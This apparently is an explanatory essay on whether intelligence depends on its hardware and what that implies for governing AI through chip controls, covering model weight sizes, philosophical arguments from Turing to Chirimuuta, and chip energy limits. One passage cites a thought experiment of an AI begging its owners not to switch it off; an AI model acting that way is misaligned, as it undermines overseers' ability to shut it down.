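# Whether intelligence depends on its hardware, and what that means for controlling AI through chips

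## The claim, and why it matters for controlling AI

Substrate independence is the view that intelligence is a pattern of computation that can run on many kinds of physical system. The substrate is the physical material that carries out the computation, such as the silicon chips in a data centre or the neurons in a brain. Critics hold that the material limits what thinking a system can do and how efficiently it can do it.

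The dispute has mattered in practice since October 2022, when the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treat the ban as an early case of compute governance, which means steering AI development through rules on chips, data centres and the amount of computing that goes into a system. Whether such rules can work depends partly on how much an AI system needs the specific hardware they cover. People on both sides of the policy argument start from the claim that AI is software, but draw opposite conclusions.

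Intelligence here means what a system can do. Sastry and colleagues similarly define AI as the building of digital systems that perform tasks people commonly think require intelligence, which leaves out what the system experiences, if anything. Tegmark (2017), in *Substrate-Independence*, argues that neither intelligence nor consciousness depends on the material it runs in, but he still treats how a self-driving car drives and whether it feels like anything to be that car as separate problems. Someone could be certain that no chip will ever feel anything and still expect chips to outperform people at every task.

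### Three claims under one name

Independence in principle is the claim that different substrates could produce the same intelligent behaviour, given unlimited resources. Long division, for example, gives the same quotient whether it is done with a pencil, an abacus or a pocket calculator. Philosophers call such a process medium-independent, meaning that its formal structure alone defines it. Tegmark gives the usual reason for extending this point to all computation. Alan Turing showed that many different machines are universal, meaning that each can carry out any computation the others can, given enough memory and time. A character in a computer game therefore could not tell whether the game was running on a desktop or a phone. Tegmark adds that computation always needs some substrate, but that most of the substrate's details don't matter.

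"Enough memory and time" could be more than anyone can supply. Practical independence is the stronger claim that the behaviour could come from a different substrate using a feasible amount of time, energy and material. Timekeeping in wristwatches meets this standard, since shops sell watches that use a spring and gears as well as watches that use a quartz crystal and a battery. The philosopher Chirimuuta (2026) gives a stricter definition in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, with two conditions. There must be a formal description of the system that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material, and the description must be rich enough to account for everything that observers have found the system able to do. The second condition rules out toy models that reproduce only one of a system's many abilities. "Feasible" means possible under the laws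 of nature with the resources people can reasonably expect to have, leaving aside technologies that nobody knows how to build.

Independence from hardware can hold in principle but not in practice. Chirimuuta's example is a Babbage machine, named after the Victorian inventor who designed a general-purpose computer made of metal gears. Such a machine could in principle run Microsoft Word, but nobody could build one big enough and fast enough. At one operation a second, it would take about 32 years to do the billion operations that a laptop finishes in under a second.

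Portability is a narrower idea still, meaning how easily an existing AI model can move to other available hardware and work as well there. A photo file is very portable because it opens on almost any make of phone or laptop. Practical independence can hold without portability. For example, two rival video game consoles may cost about the same and play equally elaborate games, but a game made for one won't run on the other until the studio reworks the program.

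The same gap can exist in AI. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, points out that digital computers use a lot of energy and require precise fabrication, but that this makes it possible to run exactly the same model on physically different pieces of hardware. Hinton calls such a model immortal. He also describes an alternative that uses low-power analogue hardware and a training method that exploits the quirks of one individual device. A second device might well acquire the same abilities by training from scratch, but nobody could copy them from the first device, because the second would have different quirks.

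These claims are easy to confuse, partly because "different hardware" covers such a range. Chirimuuta counts a substrate as fundamentally different only when the chemistry changes, as between silicon and carbon compounds, or between either of those and living cells. Nvidia and Huawei chips are both silicon, so a person could doubt that silicon will ever match a brain and still expect a model to move between American and Chinese chips with little trouble. A person could also think that silicon can match a brain but that models are hard to move between chips. Chirimuuta allows in a footnote that today's AI models may in practice depend on their medium, since they run feasibly only on specialised hardware.

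### Models, chips and compute

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as the next piece of an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on enormous amounts of text and other data, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The finished model consists of the resulting weights and a short program. Running it on new input is called inference. A language model generates its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

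Compute can mean either the computing power available or the total number of operations used to train or run a model. Operations are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Computing power is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. Sastry and colleagues list compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. They report that the compute used for notable models doubled roughly every six months after 2010, growing by a factor of about 350 million in 13 years. A single training run uses vastly more compute than a single answer, but models produce so many answers that inference, which means running a trained model, takes up most of the world's AI computing.

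An AI chip is a processor built for this arithmetic and for use in data centres. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, originally designed to draw images), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. A laptop processor performs the same operations, but far fewer at once. Memory matters as much as arithmetic. According to Nvidia, its H200, a chip from 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory and can read 4.8 terabytes a second.

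### A file and the machines that run it

A model with a trillion one-byte weights fills a 1-terabyte file, which is 8 trillion bits. A line that carries 1 gigabit per second can deliver it in 8,000 seconds, or about two hours and thirteen minutes.

These numbers are realistic. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights stored at one byte each. It is an open-weight model, so anyone may download and run it. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide for users of a computing cluster, recommends allowing two to four hours to download a successor of the same size. File size also depends on how many bits the developer uses to store each weight. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* describes a 2026 model with 2.8 trillion weights at about four bits each, which makes the file roughly 1.4 terabytes, compared with 2.8 terabytes at one byte each.

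An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the one-terabyte model takes eight of them, the number in one standard server. That leaves 128 gigabytes for the working data of the conversations in progress, which is tight. *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a set-up guide from the project behind vLLM, a popular program for running models, lists sixteen H200s or sixteen of Nvidia's H800s as its verified arrangement.

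A laptop could in principle run Kimi K2 from a cheap one-terabyte disk, but it would be slow. For each token, the model uses about 32 billion of its weights, and the machine has to read all 32 gigabytes of them. One H200's memory could deliver that in about 7 milliseconds. A fast laptop drive, at perhaps 5 gigabytes a second, would need more than six seconds, so an answer of 700 tokens (around 500 words) would take an hour and a quarter. Whether that is practical depends on how long the user is prepared to wait.

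Copying the file takes two hours and a little electricity, but a second set of machines costs as much as the first. In April 2026 Reuters put the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips at about $550,000 in the United States and around $1 million in China, where American export rules restrict the chips. The rules also cover the H200. A January 2026 regulation permits its export to China case by case, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank.

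Training widens the gap. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. At the American B300 price, 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 eight-chip servers would cost nearly $700 million, excluding buildings and power lines.

In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant for approved researchers, leaked, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the many derivative models that followed. Getting a file back is even harder than keeping it from leaking. Barnett points out that an owner who deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to a rival government, because ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves many more along the way.

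### Two arguments from one premise

One argument runs from these facts to control through hardware:

1. An AI model is software, and software copies at almost no cost.
2. Nobody can reliably hold back something that copies at almost no cost, once it is out. This applies to data and algorithms as much as to weights.
3. Training and running the most capable models takes large numbers of AI chips, which are physical objects that few firms can make and nobody can duplicate over a wire.
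4. So the hardware is the only part that a government can hold, and control should act there.

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the online essay Keep the Future Human, says that software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to reproduce, while neither is true of hardware. Sastry and colleagues compare the inputs to AI and similarly find that chips are easier to detect, count and withhold than the rest. In the 2023 podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim, a compute governance researcher, adds that two people cannot use the same chip's capacity at once, whereas any number can use the same algorithm.

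The opposed argument begins in the same place:

1. An AI model is software, and software can run on many machines.
2. Machines beyond the reach of the controls exist, or someone can build them at a bearable price, and AI models work about as well on them.
3. A developer who cannot get the controlled machines will use the others.
4. So control of particular machines will fail.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes a similar argument, citing China's response to American export controls. Chinese firms stockpiled chips, used cloud computing to get around the rules and, most importantly according to the paper, sped up innovation at home.

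Neither argument depends much on whether intelligence is independent of its hardware in principle. The case for control is compatible with that independence, but it depends on two practical conditions. First, a copied model must be able to run on someone else's chips of the same kind, because a stolen model that worked only on the machine that trained it, like Hinton's analogue device, would be no great worry. Second, hardware outside the controls must be unable to do the same job, or able to do it only with serious drawbacks, because restricting the controlled chips would achieve nothing if cheap and plentiful substitutes worked equally well.

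The case against control requires practical independence to hold for those substitutes. If the developer wants to move an existing model rather than train a new one, the case also requires portability. Turing's universal machines don't support it, since a working Babbage Analytical Engine would also be universal but far too slow for modern AI. The two sides therefore disagree about what the uncontrolled machines can do and how much more the same work costs on them. The answer could easily differ between training and inference, or change from one year to the next.

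Barnett's position shows why the difference between training and inference matters for controlling AI through chips. He accepts that models are software and easy to copy, and concludes that restrictions must take effect before a dangerous model exists, while developing one still takes a large and conspicuous cluster. Afterwards, the rules would have to cover every small group of chips able to run a copy, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult. On this view, easy copying is a reason to control the chips that train models, but it also makes chip controls much less effective once training is over.

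Another objection to chip control is that better methods keep lowering the amount of compute a given ability takes. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Heim, worried that a home computer might eventually be enough, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concedes the risk even while calling compute a convenient point of control. This objection is often raised alongside the argument about substitute machines, but it concerns how many machines a developer needs rather than which kind, so it would apply even if AI models ran only on Nvidia chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) answers that the same improvements usually make the largest models better too, so developers with a lot of compute can use them to build stronger defences. That may be right, but such defences address a dangerous ability after it has spread, whereas chip controls are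 mostly meant to stop it from spreading.

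## Philosophical arguments for and against hardware independence

The philosophical case for hardware independence combines the theorem that one computer can imitate any other with the claim that thinking is a kind of computation. Few critics dispute the theorem. Some deny that it applies to brains, and others accept that it might but argue that the imitation would require too many resources.

### Turing's universal machine

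Before anyone had built an electronic computer, Alan Turing (1936) set out in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* to define which numbers a person could calculate by following fixed rules. He replaced the person with an imaginary machine that reads a paper tape divided into squares, one square at a time, and is always in one of a finite number of internal conditions. At each step, the machine follows a rule for its current condition and the symbol on the current square. It may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change to another condition. A table of these rules describes the machine completely.

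A table is a string of symbols, so it can go on a tape too. Turing converted the table for a machine that prints 010101... forever into a 47-digit number. He then designed a single universal machine that reads any other machine's table from its own tape and consults it at every step to print whatever that machine would have printed. A modern computer runs a program in much the same way.

The proof does not specify what the machine is made of. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) argues that it has no theoretical importance that computers and nervous systems both use electricity, because Babbage's Analytical Engine would have been entirely mechanical yet equivalent in principle to an electronic computer. Turing added that chemical processes in the nervous system matter at least as much as electrical ones, a point that critics of hardware independence now rely on.

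The theorem does not establish how much speed or storage a computer needs for a given task, or whether anyone could build one with enough. Turing said that one digital computer could do the work of all the others "considerations of speed apart", and he estimated that Babbage's engine would have been about 100 times slower than a Manchester computer that was itself slow for 1950. When he asked whether a computer could pass for a person in conversation, he assumed it had adequate storage, a suitable increase in speed and the right program.

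The proof of universality also covers only what discrete-state machines can do. It doesn't establish whether a brain's activity falls within that class, which depends on how brains work. Discrete-state machines jump between definite states, and Turing noted that strictly speaking no such machines exist, because everything really moves continuously. A digital computer can often approximate a continuous process as closely as its user likes, but each improvement takes more memory and time.

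### From machines to minds

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a reason to think that minds, like programs, don't need one particular kind of machinery. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) argued against the theory that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. If the theory were true, the same state would have to be possible in the brain of every mammal, reptile and mollusc that feels pain, including the octopus, and impossible in any creature that doesn't feel pain. Putnam admitted that evolution might have arrived at the same state more than once, since octopus and mammal eyes are almost identical in structure although they evolved from different kinds of cell. But the theory was supposed to cover every mental state, so it would fail if octopuses and mammals shared even one, such as hunger, that had a different physical basis in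 each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that they do.

Hilary Putnam proposed that a mental state is a functional state, defined by its causes and effects. A table like a Turing machine's, but with probabilities, would list how each state and set of sensory inputs leads to other states and to movements. For example, an animal counts as thirsty only if it tends to seek drink and stops once it has had enough. Philosophers call this view functionalism. Because the table doesn't specify what the states are made of, different physical systems could have the same mental state, a possibility called multiple realisability.

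Putnam presented this as an empirical hypothesis, and his evidence supports less than people often conclude from it. An octopus brain and a human brain have very different layouts, but both consist of living neurons that signal with electricity and chemicals. The comparison is a good reason to think hunger doesn't need a mammal's brain, but a much weaker reason to think it doesn't need cells.

John Haugeland made the stronger claim in 1985 and coined the term medium independence for it. In *Two senses of medium independence*, Williams retells Haugeland's example of a chess game played with 32 radio-controlled helicopters on 64 rooftops. This would be real chess because the rules don't specify what the pieces are made of. Billiards is different because the size, shape and texture of the equipment affect the game. Haugeland suggested that brain cells and electronic circuits might be two media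 for equivalent systems, in which case a computer's mind could be as genuine as helicopter chess. He qualified this with a "maybe", and that caution is warranted because the chess example doesn't show that thinking is more like chess than like billiards.

Gualtiero Piccinini, another philosopher, argues that thinking, to the extent that it is computation, is like chess in not depending on a particular medium. He distinguishes this medium independence from multiple realisability, and Chirimuuta explains the difference with a mousetrap. People can build a mousetrap in many ways, such as with a spring or a cage, but it has to hold a mouse, so its parts need certain physical properties, such as rigidity. A computation can use any material with enough distinguishable states that change in the right pattern. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026),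 a conference abstract, quotes Piccinini's account of digestion, which also depends on its medium because it is defined by specific chemical changes to specific substances. A computer simulating an adding machine still gets the sum right, but one simulating digestion doesn't digest anything.

Piccinini groups the brain with the adding machine mainly because of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. The rate and timing of spikes carry information in a similar way for sight, sound and touch, and a silicon circuit can produce the same rates and timings. Williams traces the idea to a 1928 theory by the physiologist Edgar Adrian, who found the same principles of transmission across many kinds of sense organ and animal. Piccinini and Neal Anderson also cite artificial neural networks that successfully model the visual system. This evidence is more direct than Putnam's octopus example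 because it compares tissue with silicon. It shows that silicon can reproduce spikes and some of the abilities that depend on them, but it doesn't show that spikes are all that matters in the brain.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

One attempt to avoid this problem is a well-known thought experiment that copies everything a neuron does. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines replacing one neuron in a person's brain with a silicon chip that performs the same function. Sensors take in electrical signals and chemical ions, the chip computes a response, and other devices convert the result back into electrical and chemical outputs. A second chip then replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so they need converters only where they meet living tissue. The replacements continue until no neurons are left. The person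 behaves as before throughout, because each chip responds to its neighbours just as the old neuron did.

Chalmers then asks what happens to the person's conscious experience. If the all-silicon version has none, experience either disappeared all at once, when a single chip went in, or faded gradually. A sudden disappearance would be a break in the laws of nature unlike any other known. If experience faded gradually, someone halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see a tepid pink where he once saw bright red but still sincerely say he sees bright red. Joe would reason perfectly yet be wrong about everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience would not fade.

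In a second version, the person has a silicon backup for one part of the brain and a switch that changes which one is in use. If silicon gave different experiences, flipping the switch could change the person's experience of red to blue and back without the person noticing. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe. He concludes that any two systems with the same functional organisation, described finely enough, have the same experiences.

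Almost all of these arguments are about consciousness rather than behaviour. Chalmers stipulates that the chips preserve behaviour and argues that they therefore preserve consciousness. He says his principle would be unaffected if silicon could not do a neuron's job, because it applies only to systems with the same organisation. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen makes the related point that the principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons, glia (the other main cells of the brain) and similar materials can support that organisation.

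The thought experiment therefore supports only a conditional claim about intelligence, that if a chip can replace each neuron with no loss of function, the behaviour of the whole brain will survive. Chalmers sees no reason why an artificial neuron should be impossible in principle, and he thinks a lack of room for the chips would hardly matter to his argument. However, it would matter a great deal to practical independence, which depends on space, materials and power.

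Some critics accept that an AI could behave as if it were conscious but deny that it would be. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, imagine an AI that perfectly mimics human emotion and begs its owners not to switch it off. They argue that it would experience nothing, because experience requires a living body that maintains itself. Even if they are right, this would not limit what the AI could do.

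### Chemistry, energy and interpretation

The chip in Chalmers's story has to handle a lot of chemistry. When a spike reaches the end of a neuron, it usually triggers the release of neurotransmitters, molecules that cross a small gap and bind to receptors on the next cell. Their effect depends on the shapes of particular proteins. Chirimuuta relies here on the philosopher Rosa Cao, who in 2022 documented a wide range of molecular interactions that affect cognition. Some involve glia, cells that researchers have tended to overlook because they are not electrically excitable. Cao stresses that every neuron has a suite of chemical sensors, and that signalling in the brain closely resembles the ordinary metabolism of cells.

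Chirimuuta concludes that there seems to be no efficient way to reproduce these interactions without the original chemistry. Researchers simulate small parts of that chemistry on computers, but the simulations are too demanding to extend to the neural circuit behind even one mental task. Chalmers can accept all this without giving up his argument. He says that if glia matter, chips will have to replace them too. But each addition makes the chips harder to build.

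The 2026 abstract goes further, proposing that certain neurotransmitters are part of what the brain computes with. If so, it lists three possibilities: some mental operations are not computations, the brain does not carry out the kind of computation that existing mathematical theories describe, or some computations depend on their medium. Any of these would weaken the standard argument for hardware independence. The abstract points out that nobody has shown that neurotransmitters can't play this role, which is fair but is not evidence that they do.

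According to Chirimuuta's account, Zoe Drayson replied in 2025 that objections from chemistry misunderstand the claim. The physical properties of neural tissue affect how a brain processes information, but to compute is to carry out a formal system, which doesn't inherently depend on any physical property. For example, an abacus needs sliding beads to do long division, but long division can be done without them. On this view, computation in neurons is as medium-independent as computation in electronics.

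One of Chirimuuta's two answers is that the brain may not carry out a formal system. Engineers designed digital computers to do so, whereas the brain evolved without any such purpose. Neuroscientists' computational models of the brain are abstract in that they leave out most of the detail. Williams distinguishes this sense of "abstract" from the one that applies to mathematical objects. Such a model doesn't show that the brain computes, just as a weather map, which also omits nearly everything about the atmosphere, doesn't show that the weather is a calculation.

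Chirimuuta also answers that even if the brain does carry out a formal system, running it in another material might take a data centre the size of Asia. This answer matters more in practice, because even if Drayson were entirely right about what "computation" means, engineers would still not know whether they could build the machine.

In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, Maley argues against using medium independence to define computation. Williams describes Maley's example of the differential analyser, a mechanical analogue computer that solves equations by turning and shifting its parts. The size, shape and position of the parts represent the quantities in the equation, so a description that omits them misses the computation. Chirimuuta agrees with Maley about the definition but still counts most analogue computers as independent of their hardware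 in practice, because an engineer could swap a metal disc for a rigid plastic one and get the same answers.

The philosopher Paul Thagard objected to hardware independence in 2022. As Chirimuuta reports the argument, even if thinking is computation and so independent of its material in theory, the same computations may need too much energy in anything other than neurons. This is an objection only to independence in practice, and its strength depends on how many operations thinking takes and how much energy each one uses. Those figures change as engineering improves. Chirimuuta accepts that a breakthrough in power generation or computing could make feasible something now judged infeasible, though she considers it unhelpful to speculate about one.

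She also cites Milinkovic and Aru (2026), who draw a related contrast between digital and biological computation. They describe the brain as a system in which separate events, such as spikes, take place within continuous physical processes, and in which activity at one scale can't be cleanly separated from activity at another. A programmer can ignore the physics of a transistor, but in their view the brain's computation can't be separated from its physics in this way. They are mainly concerned with consciousness. The difference they identify is real, but someone would still have to show that it limits what computers can do.

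In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Timothy Bennett argues that the idea of intelligent software is flawed because what software does depends on the hardware that interprets it. The bits 01000001 can stand for the letter A or the number 65, depending on how a machine reads them, and a file of weights does nothing until a machine runs it. Bennett calls the mistake computational dualism, after the belief that the mind is a separate substance from the body. He concludes that this mistake undermines claims about how a superintelligent program would behave.

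Software does need an interpreter, so abilities belong to a model running on a machine. A chess program that takes an hour over each move will lose a three-minute game, however good its moves are. But software doesn't necessarily need a particular interpreter. If a thousand different machines give the same output from the same file, a claim about what the file does on those machines is objective. Chirimuuta quotes Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, who wrote in 1969 that, apart from its speed, a working computer's behaviour reveals almost nothing about its hardware.

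### Why evolution would exploit its materials

In her main argument, Chirimuuta tries to show that the brain's chemistry matters without checking it molecule by molecule. She defines practical independence as requiring a description of the brain that is both feasible to run in a fundamentally different material and complete enough to cover all the brain's known abilities. Today's artificial neural networks are feasible to run but far from complete. For example, they leave out the chemistry that governs how connections between neurons change, and they learn at very different rates from animals. A full molecular description might be complete, but nobody could feasibly run it. Chirimuuta argues from evolution that a description in between is unlikely to be both complete and feasible.

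She begins with a forearm used for signalling. If only "up" and "down" count, the arm carries one bit. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, it carries four. But neighbouring angles are easy to confuse, and the second code relies on the way an elbow bends, so it would not transfer to a lamp that can only be on or off. Rahul Sarpeshkar made the general point in 1998 by comparing analogue and digital computing. Analogue machines can in principle use far less energy and fewer components, but they are more vulnerable to noise.

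Morse code is at the other extreme, because only the length of each signal matters. A message can pass from a lamp to a whistle to a notebook, but the lamp's colour and brightness go unused. Digital computers similarly leave some physical properties unused, and they also use resources to keep those properties from interfering with the useful ones. In an earlier essay, *The case against medium independence* (2024), Chirimuuta gives the example of the fans that stop a computer from overheating.

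Chirimuuta argues that evolution would not have produced a brain in which only neurons' electrical spikes mattered. Neurons take a lot of resources to build and maintain, but a large nervous system helps an animal survive, so natural selection favoured brains that transmit more information with fewer resources. The most efficient way to do that is to give extra work to chemical pathways that cells already have. In a 2015 book she cites, Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin argue that most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy. Spikes use more, and the brain needs them for signals that must travel far with precise timing. A brain in which only the spikes mattered would leave most of this chemical capacity unused. Chirimuuta therefore infers that the brain depends heavily on its own material.

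The argument makes it likely that some of the brain's chemistry matters, but it does not show how much. Chirimuuta says the brain need not be perfectly efficient. She also accepts that it has to suppress noise, for instance by preventing electrical cross-talk and unwanted chemical reactions, which is roughly what a computer's fan is for. Neuroscientists have not settled how much detail a model can omit. She cites a 2018 study by Arkhipov and colleagues in which an extremely simplified model of part of the cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

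Also, a mechanism that saves energy may not add an ability. A chemical shortcut may let a neuron do something that another mechanism could also do with more energy. A machine with enough energy could then do without the shortcut and lose only efficiency. Whether it would have enough depends on how much computing it would take to simulate the brain's chemistry. Chirimuuta does not estimate this and lists it as a task for future work.

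### Limits that hold in any material

Computational complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, also deals with feasibility. Chirimuuta notes that its results hold whatever the computer is made of. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij and colleagues use it to argue that nobody can feasibly produce human-like AI by training on examples of human behaviour. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as needed of what people do in different situations. The engineer wants a general method for turning these examples into a program, of limited length, that behaves acceptably at least somewhat more often than chance. They conclude that no method can do this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

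The proof depends on an unproved assumption. The paper shows that a fast method for the engineer's problem would yield a fast method, using some random choices, for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof assumes that no such method exists for all of NP, which specialists write as NP ⊄ BPP. This is slightly stronger than the better-known conjecture that P does not equal NP. Both conjectures are widely believed.

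In October 2026, AI refuted a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a logic problem in NP, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP, so refuting it leaves P versus NP open.

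The refutation does not affect the theorem about learning, because growth can be slower than exponential and still much faster than polynomial. For example, a method that takes 2 to the power √n steps for n variables would need about 10³⁰ steps when n is 10,000, compared with 10¹² for a method that takes n³ steps.

A more serious doubt is whether the theorem limits real AI. It rules out a fast method that works for every pattern of behaviour that fits the formal description, but human behaviour is only one such pattern, and its many regularities could make it one of the easier ones. 3-SAT is hard in the same general sense, yet engineers routinely solve very large practical instances of it. Even if the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would not favour neurons over silicon, because a problem that no fast method can solve is just as hard for a method that runs in living cells.

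### Copying a brain and matching one

Chirimuuta concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware. She thinks the only feasible route is synthetic biology, which is currently far from achieving it. She counts a system as human-like only if it has the whole range of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She says artificial neural networks may already have, or may later develop, an "alien" kind of information processing that people could choose to call intelligence.

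Even if she is right that nobody can feasibly copy a brain in silicon, silicon might still match what brains do. Ruling that out would require showing that copying the brain's processes is the only feasible way to get its abilities, and for some abilities it isn't. A pocket calculator can multiply two ten-digit numbers on the power from a small solar cell, while doing the same by simulating every molecule in a human brain would take an enormous amount of computation. Turing observed in 1950 that a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He also took seriously the possibility that machines do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do.

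Chess is harder than multiplication, but a computer can also play it well without simulating a brain's chemistry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which ran on digital chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It relied on searching up to about 200 million positions a second, which no human player does.

A critic could restrict the premise to abilities that computers still lack, or to a combination of abilities. Chirimuuta's paper, for example, opens with the combination of robustness, adaptability and energy efficiency. It may well be true that only something very like living tissue can learn as flexibly as an animal on as little energy. But a less efficient system could still match the brain's results, which is what matters to a company or government willing to pay for far more energy than a brain uses.

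Chirimuuta's argument about efficiency also applies to silicon. She suggests that high-performing systems in general tend to depend on their materials. Engineers can exploit what chips do well, such as fast switching and exact copying, just as evolution exploited the chemistry of cells. The resources needed to simulate a brain are therefore a poor guide to the minimum a chip needs to produce a particular ability. To show that silicon can't match that ability, a critic would have to rule out every practical method, including those that work nothing like a brain.

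## What physics and the brain suggest about the hardware thinking needs

Thagard's objection to hardware independence would rule out many methods at once, because it holds that they all need more energy than anyone can supply. This objection is easier to test with numbers than most of the philosophical arguments are. Physics sets a minimum energy for certain steps in a computation, and engineers can measure how much energy chips use. The brain is harder to assess because nobody knows how much computing it does.

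### The least energy a computer can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so the cell is more orderly. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total disorder of the cell and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings have to become more disordered, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum heat for one bit is

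E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2, about 0.693, reflects the two states that became one. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this gives 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A watt is one joule per second, so a 1-watt lamp uses enough energy every second to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Physicists first measured the heat from erasing a single bit in 2012. In 2016 another group flipped a tiny magnetic bit using 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, only 44% above the theoretical minimum for erasing one.

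Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, depends on temperature but not on the material. It is about 3% higher for a neuron at body temperature than for a transistor at 300 kelvin, because the neuron is warmer. The limit therefore gives no reason to prefer either cells or silicon.

The limit applies only to operations that destroy information, as ordinary addition does when it replaces two numbers with their sum. A reversible computer, which would keep enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy than the limit. But a computer that erases bits can reach the limit only by erasing them extremely slowly, and erasing them faster takes more energy.

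### Why chips use so much more

Nvidia's H100, the predecessor of the H200, draws 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, about 240 million times Landauer's limit for one bit.

Part of the gap exists because one arithmetic operation involves far more than one bit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, since it also needs circuits for control and for other number formats. Each transistor needs perhaps ten to a hundred times the minimum energy, because heat would otherwise flip its state at random. An ordinary chip loses nearly all of that energy as heat when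 the transistor switches.

Sending data along wires also takes energy. To send a bit, a chip charges a wire to a certain voltage, which takes ½CV² joules, where C is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Wires on chips have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, and Ho and colleagues found that this figure hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Charging one centimetre of wire to 0.7 volts therefore takes about 0.5 picojoules, while the 16-bit operation itself takes only about 0.15. Engineers have reduced the energy arithmetic takes by shrinking transistors, but this doesn't reduce the length of wire needed to carry a signal a given distance.

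Most of a large model's weights are stored in memory chips separate from the chip that does the arithmetic, and reading them takes about 5 picojoules per bit by Ho and colleagues' figures. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new AI chip, cites a lower figure of 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3e, the fast memory that manufacturers stack beside AI processors. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites a much larger ratio for 32-bit addition, with fetching the two numbers taking about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. The ratio depends on the memory and the operation, but fetching takes far more energy in every case.

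*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) gives the example of a language model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each in the kind of memory that phones use. To produce one token, the device has to read all 14 gigabytes, which takes 2.24 joules at 20 picojoules per bit. The arithmetic is one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 14 billion operations, which would take about 0.002 joules at 0.15 picojoules each. A data centre can reduce the energy used for reading per token by answering many users together, so that each weight it fetches contributes to many tokens, but someone running a model alone on a laptop can't.

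Changing a chip's layout can save a lot of energy without changing its material. Cerebras, an American company, makes a chip from an entire silicon wafer, so data can travel a long way without leaving the silicon. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) compared the energy Cerebras's CS-3 system used to move data 161 millimetres with the energy an H100 system used to send data between chips. The CS-3 used about 34,000 times less energy per byte. This advantage applies only to moving data, and it depends on the model fitting on one wafer. Even so, the gap between these two silicon systems is far larger than the gap between chips and brains in many published comparisons.

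### How much computing a brain does

The best-known attempt to estimate the brain's computing power is Carlsmith's (2020) *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge like that one, but a cleverer builder might need fewer.

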